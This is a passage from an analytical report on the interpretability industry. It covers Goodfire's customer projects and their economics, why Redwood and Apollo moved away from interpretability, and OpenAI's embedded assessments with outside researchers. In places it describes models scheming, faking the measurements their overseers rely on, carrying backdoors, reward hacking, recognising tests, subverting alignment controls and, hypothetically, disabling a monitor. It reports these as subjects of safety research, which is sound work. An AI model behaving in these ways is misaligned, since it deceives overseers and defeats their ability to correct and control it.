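F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

The probe scored 96%, while the same Llama model scored 51% when prompted to act as a judge. The model's activations evidently contained information that prompting did not bring out. Larger models used as judges did about as well as the probe but cost more. Goodfire estimated that the probe was 10 times cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, although the figure for GPT-5 Mini is 15 times in its customer story.

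Staff from Goodfire and Rakuten carried out the study, and Rakuten deployed the filter on its agent platform. That is better evidence of value than a benchmark score, because Rakuten had to trust the filter with its customers' data. But Goodfire calls the arrangement a "research partnership" and does not say whether Rakuten paid. The published results also do not show how much personal data the filter has caught since its launch.

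### When a probe pays for itself

Suppose a firm screens ten million messages a day and has to choose between a probe and a judge. The time it takes to recover the cost of building the probe is

days = B ÷ [N × (j − p)]

where B is the building cost, N is the number of messages a day, and j and p are the costs of screening one message with the judge and with the probe. Goodfire published cost ratios, not prices, so the example needs some assumed figures. Assume that GPT-5 Mini costs $0.0002 per message, and that building the probe costs either $1 million, for a custom project at the bottom of the seven-figure range, or $150,000, for a few months of the firm's own engineers. Goodfire's ratios supply the rest.

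| | GPT-5 Mini as judge | Claude Opus 4.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, cost per day | $2,000 (assumed) | $100,000 |
| Probe, cost per day | $200 | $200 |
| Saving per day | $1,800 | $99,800 |
| Time to recover $1 million (assumed) | 556 days | 10 days |
| Time to recover $150,000 (assumed) | 83 days | 1.5 days |

The Opus column overstates the probe's likely savings, because a firm is unlikely to spend $100,000 a day on a judge when one that costs $2,000 a day performs about as well. Compared with the cheaper judge, a $1 million project would realistically pay for itself in about a year and a half. If the judge costs 15 times as much as the probe, as in the customer story, instead of 10 times, the payback time falls only to 536 days, because the probe already saves 90% of the judge's cost at the lower ratio.

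Message volume and the judge's price matter much more. At 100,000 messages a day, the firm would save $18 a day and need about 150 years to recover $1 million. If the judge's price fell by half while the probe's cost stayed the same, the payback time at ten million messages a day would rise to 1,250 days. Prices for a given level of ability have tended to fall quickly, so a firm that signs a long contract for a probe takes a considerable risk.

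A probe is harder to justify over a fine-tuned classifier like DeBERTa than over a judge. The classifier is smaller than the sidecar model, so it should cost less to run. Assuming it costs $100 a day, a firm that only needs to find personal data will never recover the extra cost of a probe.

Goodfire acknowledged that fine-tuning is the better choice in some settings. It argues for probes because a firm can add new ones to the same sidecar at almost no extra running cost and without disturbing the old ones. In this example, three separate classifiers would cost $300 a day, while three probes would still cost about $200. The firm could instead train one classifier to do all three jobs, but it would then have to check that each new job hadn't made the classifier worse at the others. Probes therefore best suit a company with many messages and a long, changing list of things to look for.

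### Models of DNA and disease

Goodfire's scientific partners include Prima Mente, an AI neuroscience company that had trained a seven-billion-parameter model called Pleiades on human DNA and the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. Pleiades could help detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood, but Prima Mente didn't know which signals it was using, and testing the thousands of possible signals in a laboratory would have been expensive.

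For Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of the Pleiades model and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the model's performance, and all nine were strongly related to the length of the DNA fragments. The researchers had expected chemical marks on the DNA to matter most, because earlier studies had linked those marks to Alzheimer's.

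They then tested fragment length without Pleiades. They took seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 most consistently useful across repeated samples of the training data. The training data came from 81 people, about half with Alzheimer's. They tested whether a simple statistical model based on the 11 measures could identify the patients in a separate group of 25 people.

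| Measures used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Chemical marks | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did better than guessing, but it may not be a better signal than the other two, because the test group was small and the confidence intervals overlap widely. Goodfire also warned that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. The full classifier scored only 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, which suggests it doesn't simply detect any brain disease.

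Cancer researchers were already studying fragment length, so someone might have tried it for Alzheimer's without interpretability. Goodfire's more modest claim is that the researchers learned what to test first by looking inside Pleiades, which could be very useful to a company with limited laboratory time. But Goodfire also advertises the result as the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering such a model, which seems premature after a test on 25 people.

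Goodfire measured these results using data from Prima Mente. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* describes how the company's scientists joined Prima Mente's team and reports that experiments to validate the biomarkers were under way. The trade publication GEN has reported that Prima Mente is running studies that follow people over time. Goodfire presents the project as a customer story but doesn't disclose any payment.

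The earlier work with the Arc Institute was closer to an academic collaboration. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* (February 2025) describes sparse autoencoders trained on Evo 2, Arc's model of DNA from all domains of life. The autoencoders' features matched known biology, including the parts of DNA that encode proteins, the shapes proteins fold into, and stretches of DNA left behind by viruses. Goodfire and Arc measured how closely many of these features matched existing annotations. Several Goodfire researchers became co-authors of the Evo 2 paper, which later appeared in *Nature*.

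Matching a feature to known biology shows that the method works, but it doesn't teach Arc new biology. Ho told Sequoia Capital that the unmatched features might represent unknown biological concepts or just be steps in the model's computation. Steering could eventually be more useful, but in 2025 Goodfire had only "early signs of life" from it. Arc is a nonprofit, and neither organisation has announced a payment.

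Goodfire announced a collaboration with the Mayo Clinic in September 2025, giving aims such as finding new signs of disease in genomic models, but no results. The work has since led to EVEE, a free resource that uses Evo 2 to predict the effects of 4.2 million genetic variants and suggest how they might cause disease. AI Engineer's *Goodfire*, a company profile, describes EVEE's contents as "research outputs, not diagnoses". Goodfire reports state-of-the-art accuracy for the predictions, but accuracy on known variants doesn't show that patients benefit.

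The Mayo announcement also discloses that the clinic has a financial interest in Goodfire's technology and may receive revenue from it. Even if Mayo pays for the research, its decision to work with Goodfire is therefore weaker evidence of demand than a purchase by a hospital with no such interest.

Goodfire lists other results that could interest buyers. In one project, using feedback from a materials model's internals produced about 30% more viable candidates with the desired properties. In another, probes detected when a language model had already reached an answer but was still writing out its reasoning. Stopping the model at that point cut token use by up to 68% with little loss of accuracy. This could save money for companies that pay per token, but Goodfire names no customer that has used it this way.

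### What is known about revenue

Goodfire has not published its revenue, its number of paying customers or the value of any contract, and none of the four projects above has a public price. The company switches between the terms "customers", "partners" and "collaborations". Labenz wrote on The Cognitive Revolution in March 2026 that Goodfire had landed "a first wave of blue-chip customers", and that a couple of them had discovered the company through his podcast. He presumably heard this from the founders.

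Goodfire appears to be trying to sell to large companies. In May 2026 it announced that it had passed a SOC 2 Type II audit, a review of security controls that corporate buyers often require from suppliers.

The published prices give a rough idea of how much Goodfire needs to sell. One $1 million project brings in as much as 83 Silico subscriptions do in a year. If investors valued Goodfire at 20 times its annual revenue (an assumed figure), its $1.25 billion valuation would require $62.5 million a year, or about 63 projects of $1 million each or 5,200 subscriptions. Projects need scarce researchers, which limits how many Goodfire can run at once. Subscriptions are easier to expand, but Goodfire makes little on each one.

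Labenz asked whether selling this expertise cheaply through Silico would undercut the large contracts. Balsam expected to keep both. He compared Silico to coding agents, which he thought had not reduced the number of software jobs, because better tools still need skilled people to direct them. He may be right for now, but a customer could also use Silico to learn to do the work it once hired Goodfire for.

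### Other companies

Tilde, founded in 2024, was an early competitor. According to Contrary Research, it raised $8 million and released Sieve, a system for applying sparse autoencoders, a week before Ember came out. Tilde tested Sieve on code generation. Goodfire acknowledged that sparse autoencoders beat ordinary probes on this task when data was limited. By August 2025 Tilde had shifted to infrastructure that makes interpretability models cheaper to train, so its natural customers are other researchers, who are far fewer than the companies that use chatbots.

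Contrary also listed two smaller firms. Reticular interprets protein models, so it depends on much the same scientific demand as Goodfire's work with Arc. Wisent sells activation-based steering and filters that it can adapt to a small dataset in minutes. Its methods are closer to the simple ones that did well in comparisons, but a small lead over a customer's own engineers may be hard to protect.

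Three other startups have used interpretability in different ways. Guide Labs builds language models meant to be interpretable from the start, so its customers would have to adopt a new model rather than buy an explanation of the one they have. Leap Labs began in 2023 with tools for interpreting models and later turned to finding patterns in scientific data. Martian used its research on predicting models' behaviour to build a router, which sends each request to a model that should answer it well at a low price. Customers can judge the router by their bills and the quality of the answers, without caring how Martian makes the predictions.

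Fiddler, Arthur and TruEra, all founded in 2018 or 2019, sold software for explaining models' outputs before chatbots became common. They served businesses such as banks, whose models made predictions from tables of data. If a model rejected a loan application, the software could estimate how much the applicant's income or debts had contributed. Many such methods vary the inputs and observe how the output changes, so they don't require access to the model's activations.

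All three companies put more weight on monitoring over time. Fiddler started out selling "explainable AI" but later described its product as observability, which means tracking how models perform in use. Arthur, which had combined monitoring with explanations from early on, added a filter for language models' inputs and outputs in 2023. Snowflake, a data storage company, bought TruEra in 2024 for its tools for evaluating and monitoring AI applications. Explanations remained useful as part of a larger product, but none of the three grew into a large independent company by selling explanations alone.

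Monitoring may be easier to sell than explanations because a business needs monitoring every day but needs explanations mainly when something has gone wrong. Rakuten's filter, for example, uses interpretability methods to check its customers' messages continuously.

### What a lasting market would need

An interpretability supplier needs access to the weights of the models its customers care about. Prima Mente could give Goodfire its own model, and Arc published the weights of Evo 2, but a company that rents a closed model can't share or publish the weights. Rakuten instead ran an open sidecar model, which works for examining text but can't show why a different model gave a false answer or whether that model's output conceals something.

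Better open models would ease this constraint. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed considerably, and that Goodfire had repeated its data debugging work on models as large as Moonshot's Kimi K3. But few commercial developers are likely to also publish their training data, as Ai2 did for Olmo.

Access is of little commercial use if a cheaper tool does the same job. Rakuten's probe was much cheaper than a judge but had no clear advantage over a fine-tuned classifier on the single task the companies tested. Prima Mente had fewer alternatives, because it couldn't prompt Pleiades, and searching through thousands of signals would have used up its laboratory time. Scientific models therefore look like the better market by this criterion, although far fewer companies train them than run chatbots.

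The customer must also prefer buying to building. Balsam said that nearly every frontier lab uses guardrails based on probes, with OpenAI as a possible exception. He said Anthropic, for example, uses them to decide when to hand a request from its Mythos model to the less capable Opus. The labs clearly find it worthwhile to read activations, but they can train the probes themselves, so their demand for interpretability may never become a market for outside suppliers.

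Contrary Research named in-house interpretability teams and free tools from groups such as EleutherAI among Goodfire's main risks. Ho responds that an independent company can work on many partners' models and apply what it learns from one to another. This argument is more convincing for Prima Mente, which has expertise in biology and little reason to employ interpretability researchers, than for a lab that already employs them.

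General coding agents are also a growing alternative for smaller companies. Balsam argued that Silico has better research judgement than these agents because Goodfire's researchers wrote its instructions by hand, and that it handles very large models more easily. Both advantages could shrink as general agents improve, even though Silico's own agents would improve too.

Regulation could create demand even where customers see no direct saving. Contrary cited the European Union's AI Act as a reason to expect growth, since it requires high-risk systems to be transparent. But the law requires developers to make a system's output understandable to the organisations that use it, not to study its activations, so documentation, testing and older kinds of explanation may be enough. Privacy law gives Rakuten a reason to protect its customers' data, but a fine-tuned classifier could do this just as well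 as a probe.

Prima Mente is the only one of the four partners for which Goodfire mentions regulatory approval as a goal. Goodfire wrote in its customer story that Prima Mente had to narrow its signals to validate specific biomarkers and move towards approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. A test based on 11 measures of fragment length would be much easier to examine than a seven-billion-parameter model, but it would still have to identify patients accurately in much larger studies. Once the test existed, people could use it without looking inside Pleiades.

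## What the groups that changed direction say about why

Redwood and Apollo both stopped doing interpretability research, but in very different circumstances. Redwood's leaders lost confidence in the research over the winter of 2022–23. Apollo still hoped to expand its interpretability team in December 2024 and dropped the idea months later, when labs and governments were asking for its evaluations. People from both organisations gave their fullest accounts afterwards, when they already had new work to promote, so the date of each account matters.

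### How Redwood lost confidence

Buck Shlegeris and his colleague Ryan Greenblatt discussed Redwood Research's history with interpretability in its first podcast, recorded in mid-2025. Redwood took up interpretability in late 2021, after researchers at Anthropic shared unpublished work on reverse-engineering language models. Shlegeris also thought the subject would suit him because he was good at inventing mathematical concepts. He now considers this a poor reason, because that skill mattered much less than he expected. The Clearer Thinking podcast had earlier introduced him as the leader of Redwood's interpretability research, so he was giving up his own project when he turned against it.

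Two lines of work changed their minds. One was causal scrubbing, which gave unimpressive scores to explanations they had believed. The other was Greenblatt's mostly unpublished project on how very small language models, with two to four layers, predict whether the next word is "is" or "was". He chose this task because it accounts for a fairly large part of such a model's performance, not because he expected a neat answer.

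Greenblatt rewrote the model's preference as a sum:

preference for "is" over "was" = first-order terms + second-order terms + third-order terms + …

The first-order terms are the effects of individual words, and the higher-order terms are the effects of combinations of words. He then read a lot of web text to work out what each term did, and found many small rules. For example, the model's attention to a word increased slightly if the word had a capital letter, and some second-order terms subtracted part of what the first-order terms had added. He found no easy way to write all this down, and no obvious way to reproduce the model's choices except by training another model.

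Greenblatt thinks other researchers often miss this kind of mess because they choose behaviours that are easy to explain and then mistake one mechanism for the whole explanation. His own evidence is limited because he studied tiny models, he regards some of his methods as misguided, and outsiders can't check his unpublished results.

He and Shlegeris also suspect that neural networks may have no neat description. Biologists can explain a good deal about a cell in terms of proteins, because the parts of a protein are attached and interact far more with each other than with anything else. Shlegeris doubts that a neural network contains groups of parts like this. If he is right, every description simpler than the network's own mathematics will leave out a lot.

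The doubts became acute in December 2022, during a week's break in REMIX, Redwood's programme for explaining small models. Shlegeris remembers wondering then whether mechanistic interpretability deserved so much of Redwood's effort. He and Greenblatt tried to list problems that nobody could solve without using model internals. For many of these problems, the sensible first project didn't require an explanation that a person could understand. Greenblatt sees later work at Anthropic as support for this view. Researchers there practised finding hidden flaws in models, and they needed only to notice which features were active.

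Redwood abandoned its work on model internals gradually. In the first half of 2023, it looked for problems where methods that use internals would have an advantage over methods that use only a model's outputs. One project tried to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Another produced a benchmark for measurement tampering, in which a model fakes the measurements that its overseers rely on. Simple methods did best in both projects, so detailed explanations of the internals had little to add. Later that year, Redwood moved into AI control, the study of how to use AI models safely even if they may be working against their developers.

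### The argument over how much to explain

Statements from 2023 support much of this account. In August, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* suggested that Redwood may have stopped working on interpretability because almost anything people want to do with it is easier without it. This was an outsider's guess, but it is close to what Shlegeris and Greenblatt said two years later.

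The most detailed argument from the period is *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a written discussion from December 2023, a year after Shlegeris expressed his doubts in the classroom. The participants, including Shlegeris, debated how complete an explanation has to be. The sceptics argued that an explanation of a large model would need to account for about 99% of its performance. Their measure worked like the causal scrubbing score, except that the baseline was a crude predictor based on how often words or pairs of words occur.

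Suppose the baseline's loss is 7.0, GPT-4's is 2.0, and that of its weaker predecessor, GPT-3.5, is 2.1. Treated as an explanation of GPT-4, the older model would score

(7.0 − 2.1) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 98%

even though it lacks everything that makes GPT-4 better. The losses here are invented to match the sceptics' rough estimate that anything below 98% would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5. An explanation that scored 90% could therefore cover grammar and common facts but leave out every ability that worries safety researchers.

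Neel Nanda found this point compelling but did not accept the 99% standard. He thought the important differences between the two models probably lay in a few places where one gets something right and the other gets it wrong. If so, researchers could study those places without explaining everything else. He also thought some of the missing performance might come from the tests, because replacing activations disturbs a network in ways unrelated to the explanation. The sceptics saw no reason to blame the test rather than the explanation.

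Nanda thought the best existing explanation of a single component was of an attention head in GPT-2 small that suppresses words the model would otherwise copy from earlier in the text. Researchers he had mentored could recover 77% of the head's effect by restricting it to this kind of behaviour, but only 30–40% with a more specific account of how it worked. The sceptics didn't consider 30–40% a complete explanation of even one head. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* leaves this disagreement open, but Nanda said he would be notably less optimistic if someone convinced him 99% was necessary.

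The 99% standard makes sense for someone who wants to rule out scheming by examining a model, but not for someone who only wants a probe. The sceptics accepted this distinction. They were enthusiastic about some other uses of model internals, thought mechanistic interpretability deserved some resources, and wanted more projects that compared it with other methods. Two years later, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind adopted much the same approach.

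Two anonymous safety researchers described Redwood from the outside in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023). They understood that it was moving away from circuits research, and reported that about ten people had been laid off or had otherwise left, including two who had co-written the causal scrubbing report. They also thought Redwood should write up causal scrubbing as a proper academic paper. They warned readers not to assume they were completely unbiased.

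One reply disputed the critics' account of Redwood's funding and experience. The critics had written that Redwood received much more funding than any other nonprofit lab Open Philanthropy supported. The reply pointed out that OpenAI had received $30 million as a nonprofit, 50% more than Redwood. Neither side thought Redwood was short of money, so a lack of funding probably doesn't explain its change of direction. The departures are harder to interpret, because they could have caused the change or resulted from it.

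### Redwood's view in hindsight

In the 2025 podcast, Shlegeris and Greenblatt criticized their own work at least as harshly as the critics had. Greenblatt said many of their failures happened because they weren't very good researchers at the time and had poor instincts about when to drop a method. Shlegeris wished they had behaved like biologists with the first microscope, running many simple experiments and reporting whatever looked interesting. He also said they should have chosen to "not do interpretability, basically".

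If Redwood chose its experiments badly, its failure is weaker evidence against interpretability, because another group might have done better. Even if Redwood should never have entered the field, the reason may have more to do with Redwood than with the field. Shlegeris thinks its staff are best at working out how a reckless company in a hurry could still reduce risk. Ambitious interpretability makes little use of that skill, since complete success would let a company simply check whether its model was plotting against it.

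Temperament may also have mattered. Shlegeris said he and Greenblatt tend to set a goal, such as explaining "is" and "was", and get annoyed when they miss it, whereas Nanda looks for projects that will show something good. Shlegeris now thinks interpretability may be worthwhile for reasons other than the ones he started with. Greenblatt wondered whether Redwood had overcorrected and now did too little ambitious research. One bet he considers neglected is training a decoder to translate a model's hidden reasoning into something people can read, which resembles Transluce's recent work.

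In 2023, people were already writing about the low scores and the competition from simpler methods, so at least these two reasons did not come from hindsight. Both men have since had more success with other research, which can make their decision look inevitable.

### Apollo's change of plan

Apollo Research treated interpretability as a gamble from the start. In its May 2023 launch post, it described plans to scale up its experiments and "fail fast", so that it could either commit more to the work or stop it. In a job advertisement that August, it said success would mean using interpretability tools in its model evaluations, because it expected the combination to give stronger assurance than behavioural tests alone.

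A year after the launch, Apollo Research (2024) reported mostly negative results for its Local Interaction Basis, a method meant to find features that matter to a network's computation and interact with few others. The team had tried to invent both a new theory and a technique based on it in about nine months. It had also moved to large models before it was sure of its results on toy ones. For the first six months, Apollo had kept its interpretability research private in case it helped others build more capable AI, and it found that the lack of outside criticism was a bigger drawback than it had expected.

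After negative results, Apollo concluded that the field needed more basic research, and its team began working on parameter decomposition. Under the 2023 plan, it might have left the field at this point, but negative results alone were evidently not enough to make it do so.

Apollo Research's *18-month update* (13 December 2024) said that Apollo's leaders still wanted a larger interpretability team. They thought most research in the field followed the same directions as the frontier labs' own work. They wanted an organisation outside the labs to look for flaws in interpretability methods and improve them, and they hoped Apollo could be that organisation. At this point, the labs' dominance was Apollo's main argument for staying in the field.

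The plan depended on finding a large funder. Apollo had about nine months of funding and no philanthropic donor committed to giving it at least a million dollars a year. Fundraising took up much of its leaders' time. It had already lost some researchers to industry jobs because it couldn't match the salaries or make firm offers quickly enough.

Apollo's evaluations were in a stronger position. It had tested OpenAI's o1 model before release, and its finding that several frontier models were capable of scheming got wide press coverage. It worked with the UK's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and was starting partnerships with Amazon and Microsoft. Contracts with governments and labs brought in some income. Meanwhile, early tests suggested its deception probes weren't reliable enough to use alone.

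Apollo changed its plan within a few months. Lee Sharkey, who had led the interpretability team, explained the decision after he moved to Goodfire, in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*. He said he and his colleagues had thought it better for Apollo "to really double down on the evals side of things". That left his team "a bit in the lurch", although they all agreed it was the right step.

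Sharkey did not mention any experiment that had turned Apollo against interpretability. His account suggests that its leaders chose between two programmes they still believed in, and put their limited time and money into the one that was doing better. However, he had reasons to be tactful, since he had co-founded Apollo, was still somewhat involved with it, and had just found a new home for his research.

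### The move to Goodfire

Sharkey moved to Goodfire with Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq in the first half of 2025. In late January, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* still listed Apollo as their employer. Sharkey had joined Goodfire by its April funding round, and in early June, episode 41 of the podcast AXRP (2025) introduced him as having recently left Apollo.

The two organisations already had close ties. Tom McGrath of Goodfire was one of Apollo's three official advisers by April 2024, and Sharkey had introduced McGrath to his Goodfire co-founder, Eric Ho. Speaking within months of the events, Sharkey recalled making the introduction perhaps six months before Apollo's decision. The gap must have been longer, since Goodfire existed by the summer of 2024 and Apollo was still looking for money to expand interpretability that December.

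Nathan Labenz, the interviewer, suggested that Goodfire's $50 million for staff and computing power must have made it more attractive than an organisation that depended on philanthropy, and Sharkey agreed completely. In May 2026, a year after the move, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, applied parameter decomposition to language models. Apollo probably could not have paid for the same work on its 2024 budget.

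Not everyone on the team went to Goodfire. Stefan Heimersheim, who worked on both parameter decomposition and the deception probes, joined the nonprofit FAR.AI and is now at Google DeepMind, according to his FAR.AI profile, *Stefan Heimersheim*. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, the first author of the probe study, stayed at Apollo. Apollo's job advertisement *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* lists him on the evaluations team.

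Sharkey had been through something similar in an earlier job at Conjecture, a company that began with interpretability research and later left it. *Lee Sharkey*, a profile by the research training programme MATS, describes his work there on sparse autoencoders. It gives no reason for the company's decision, so the case does little to explain why groups leave interpretability.

The cases are closely connected. Sharkey has worked on interpretability at three organisations, and continued after two of them stopped. Apollo's interpretability programme grew partly out of his research at Conjecture, and part of Goodfire's grew out of Apollo's. Counting Conjecture and Apollo as two separate tests of whether interpretability can survive outside the labs therefore overstates the evidence.

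### Whether the reasons explain who stayed

Sharkey joined Goodfire even though he knew that interpretability's explanations were incomplete. By the end of 2024, he and his colleagues at Apollo had openly acknowledged many problems with existing methods, including methods they had helped develop. Redwood had responded to such problems by leaving the field, whereas Sharkey's team started again with a different method. The choice seems to have depended on how complete people thought an explanation had to be and how long they were prepared to wait for better tools.

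Goodfire's July 2025 essay *On optimism for interpretability* argues for waiting. Its author expects the new science to give researchers ways of using computing power that predictably make models better aligned. The essay also argues that scheming and misleading written reasoning are hard to monitor without looking inside a model. The first claim is a forecast from a company whose business depends on it.

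Redwood's other main reason was that different work promised more safety for each person's effort. Suppose that complete success at interpretability would remove half of the risk from AI, and that a team's work raises the chance of success by one percentage point. The expected benefit is

0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5% of the risk

If the team raises interpretability's chance of success by one percentage point, its work removes 0.5% of the risk, half as much as a modest project that is sure to remove 1%. A three-point increase would remove 1.5%, more than the modest project. Nobody can measure which figure is right, so two equally careful groups can reach opposite conclusions.

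If this reason is right, groups that care only about reducing risk will tend to leave, and groups with other sources of support will tend to stay. Goodfire fits this pattern fairly well, because it can justify a project by what a biology company learns from it, even if the project does little for safety. Anthropic's interpretability team fits less well, because many people there also work on interpretability for the sake of safety. Greenblatt's explanation is that they are more optimistic about interpretability than he is, and sometimes more pessimistic about the alternatives.

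The labs' better access and greater computing power only partly explain why groups changed direction. Google DeepMind's team had both and still lowered its ambitions, while Goodfire has stayed in the field without a frontier model of its own or a lab's budget. Money better explains what happened at Apollo, whose researchers moved to an organisation that could pay for their work, but it doesn't explain what happened at Redwood, which was well funded.

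Staff departures don't explain Apollo's decision either, because by Sharkey's account the decision came before them. Goldowsky-Dill's case also suggests that an organisation can keep a skilled interpretability researcher and still stop working on interpretability.

As an explanation for changing direction, demand for evaluations fits Apollo best. Labs and governments were already paying for its tests when it chose to concentrate on them. Transluce has also published more evaluations as its work on internals has shrunk, but Redwood had no comparable customers in 2022. If groups follow demand, one that is paid to do interpretability should stay in it. This is roughly Goodfire's position, although most of its known funding has come from investors.

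Apollo Research itself has cited demand only as a reason for a later decision, to become a public benefit corporation in January 2026. It wrote that it had seen "quickly growing market demand" for its safety research and evaluations and would struggle to meet it as a nonprofit. The interpretability researchers had left most of a year earlier. The announcement was also partly a pitch, since Apollo had just raised a seed round, led by the venture firm 50Y, to build products for monitoring AI agents. Juniper Ventures invested in that round as well as in Goodfire, so at least one fund backed both approaches.

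Apollo's priorities have since shifted again. *Apollo Update May 2026* puts research on how scheming arises ahead of evaluations, because tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do. Apollo also expects models to get better at recognising when people are checking on them, and has found that they appear better aligned when they reason about oversight. A similar concern led Apollo to study model internals in 2023.

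Apollo chose to build Watcher rather than interpretability tools, but its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has never dismissed interpretability. The summary of his September 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin includes it among the approaches the field urgently needs. Hobbhahn's *The case for AGI safety products* also gives interpretability tools that work on any kind of model as an example of what a good safety product might offer.

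## Outside researchers inside OpenAI

Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce all started with interpretability at or near the centre of their work, and all three now have agreements to work inside OpenAI. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that these three groups and METR would study its models. In an embedded assessment, outside researchers work on a lab's premises with some access to its internal models and records. OpenAI asked only Goodfire to analyse model internals. It wants Apollo and Transluce to examine its training, tests and safeguards.

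### From the pledge to the pilots

OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of scheming, deception, long autonomous tasks, laboratory planning and cyberattacks.

In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argued that external tests often came too late, because outsiders usually received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while a company is using the model internally. For example, a misaligned model might tamper with its successor's training. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and nobody can check those by testing the model alone. Apollo also pointed out that models can recognise when they are being tested. It argued that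 the problem behind the break-in at Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so a final test could not have caught it.

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle gives the developer time to fix problems before the findings appear.

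Apollo Research published its own conditions on 30 September 2026 in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*. It warned that the assessments might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on a company's decisions. It proposed that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims, much as auditors do in other high-risk industries. OpenAI has given Apollo an assignment of this kind.

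By November OpenAI was presenting the pilots as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. Mowshowitz noticed that it did not mention Altman's earlier, much stronger pledge.

### What OpenAI asked each group to do

The terms below come from the groups' announcements and from OpenAI's descriptions of the work.

| | Apollo | Goodfire | Transluce |
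|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Monitoring, debugging and aligning training runs by analysing model internals | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
| Staff and duration | Six people for four months | Interpretability researchers; number and duration unclear | A team that OpenAI must approve, for six weeks from early December |
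| Access | Selected models, training data and records, monitoring systems and some staff | Model internals, using Goodfire's platform | A handful of models, their raw chains of thought, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Payment | Unclear | Unclear | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Main readers | The public | OpenAI's researchers | The public and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
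| Publication | Two reports | Findings as the work progresses | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Disagreements | Apollo may explain publicly how OpenAI's limits affected its work | Unclear | Transluce can appeal to executives and the board committee |

Apollo is looking for what it calls subversion, in which a model tries to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors aligned and under control. It will assess four claims:

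1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke it, do not produce subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

One of Apollo's reports will cover the first claim and the other will cover the rest. Apollo has a head start because it has already studied OpenAI's models with OpenAI's researchers. In the three joint projects Apollo lists, the researchers stress-tested training meant to prevent scheming, examined how models behave when they are aware of oversight, and found that as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what the grader seems to want over what the user asked for.

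None of the four claims requires Apollo to read activations, and OpenAI doesn't list activations among the things it will provide. Apollo still worries, as it did in 2023, that models will fool behavioural tests, but it now hopes to learn a good deal from training records, logs of internal use and conversations with the people who built the model.

Transluce has a narrower task: it will review tests that OpenAI already runs after the later stages of training, and judge whether they would catch problems such as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. Transluce will receive many transcripts from past training and testing. It may also use some of its own tools, and its Docent software seems well suited to the task.

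OpenAI will decide whether to grant any further access Transluce requests. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. At least one of the models it will study is for internal use only.

Goodfire's assignment is closest to the work it sells. According to OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings and will use them to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz thought this looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI".

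He has a point, since assessors normally don't report to the people whose work they assess. Goodfire's researchers could find a serious fault in a training run, help OpenAI fix it and never have to tell the public how bad it was. This arrangement may still be the quickest way to make a model safer. If OpenAI pays Goodfire for the work, that would also be better evidence of demand for interpretability than any of the takeover talks, but neither company has made clear whether Goodfire is paid.

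If OpenAI's researchers used the same Goodfire tools to guide training and to test the result, they would run into the problem that Tom McGrath wanted to avoid by keeping the two separate. Monitoring and debugging don't necessarily involve training against a detector, so the problem may never arise.

### What OpenAI can keep out of the reports

According to Apollo, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Press accounts have made this control sound broader than it is. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's final report.

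Suppose Apollo finds that a model disabled a monitor during an internal test. OpenAI could ask Apollo to cut the transcript that proves this, because it reveals how the monitor works, but could not ask it to drop the finding to avoid embarrassment. Apollo could say that it had removed evidence and how much harder this made the conclusion to judge, but readers would still have to take the finding partly on trust.

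A stricter rule applies to conversations with employees. If an engineer told Apollo's team that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it, which OpenAI calls an attestation, or if Apollo established it independently, perhaps from the logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and half-remembered remarks, but it may also keep informal warnings from the public.

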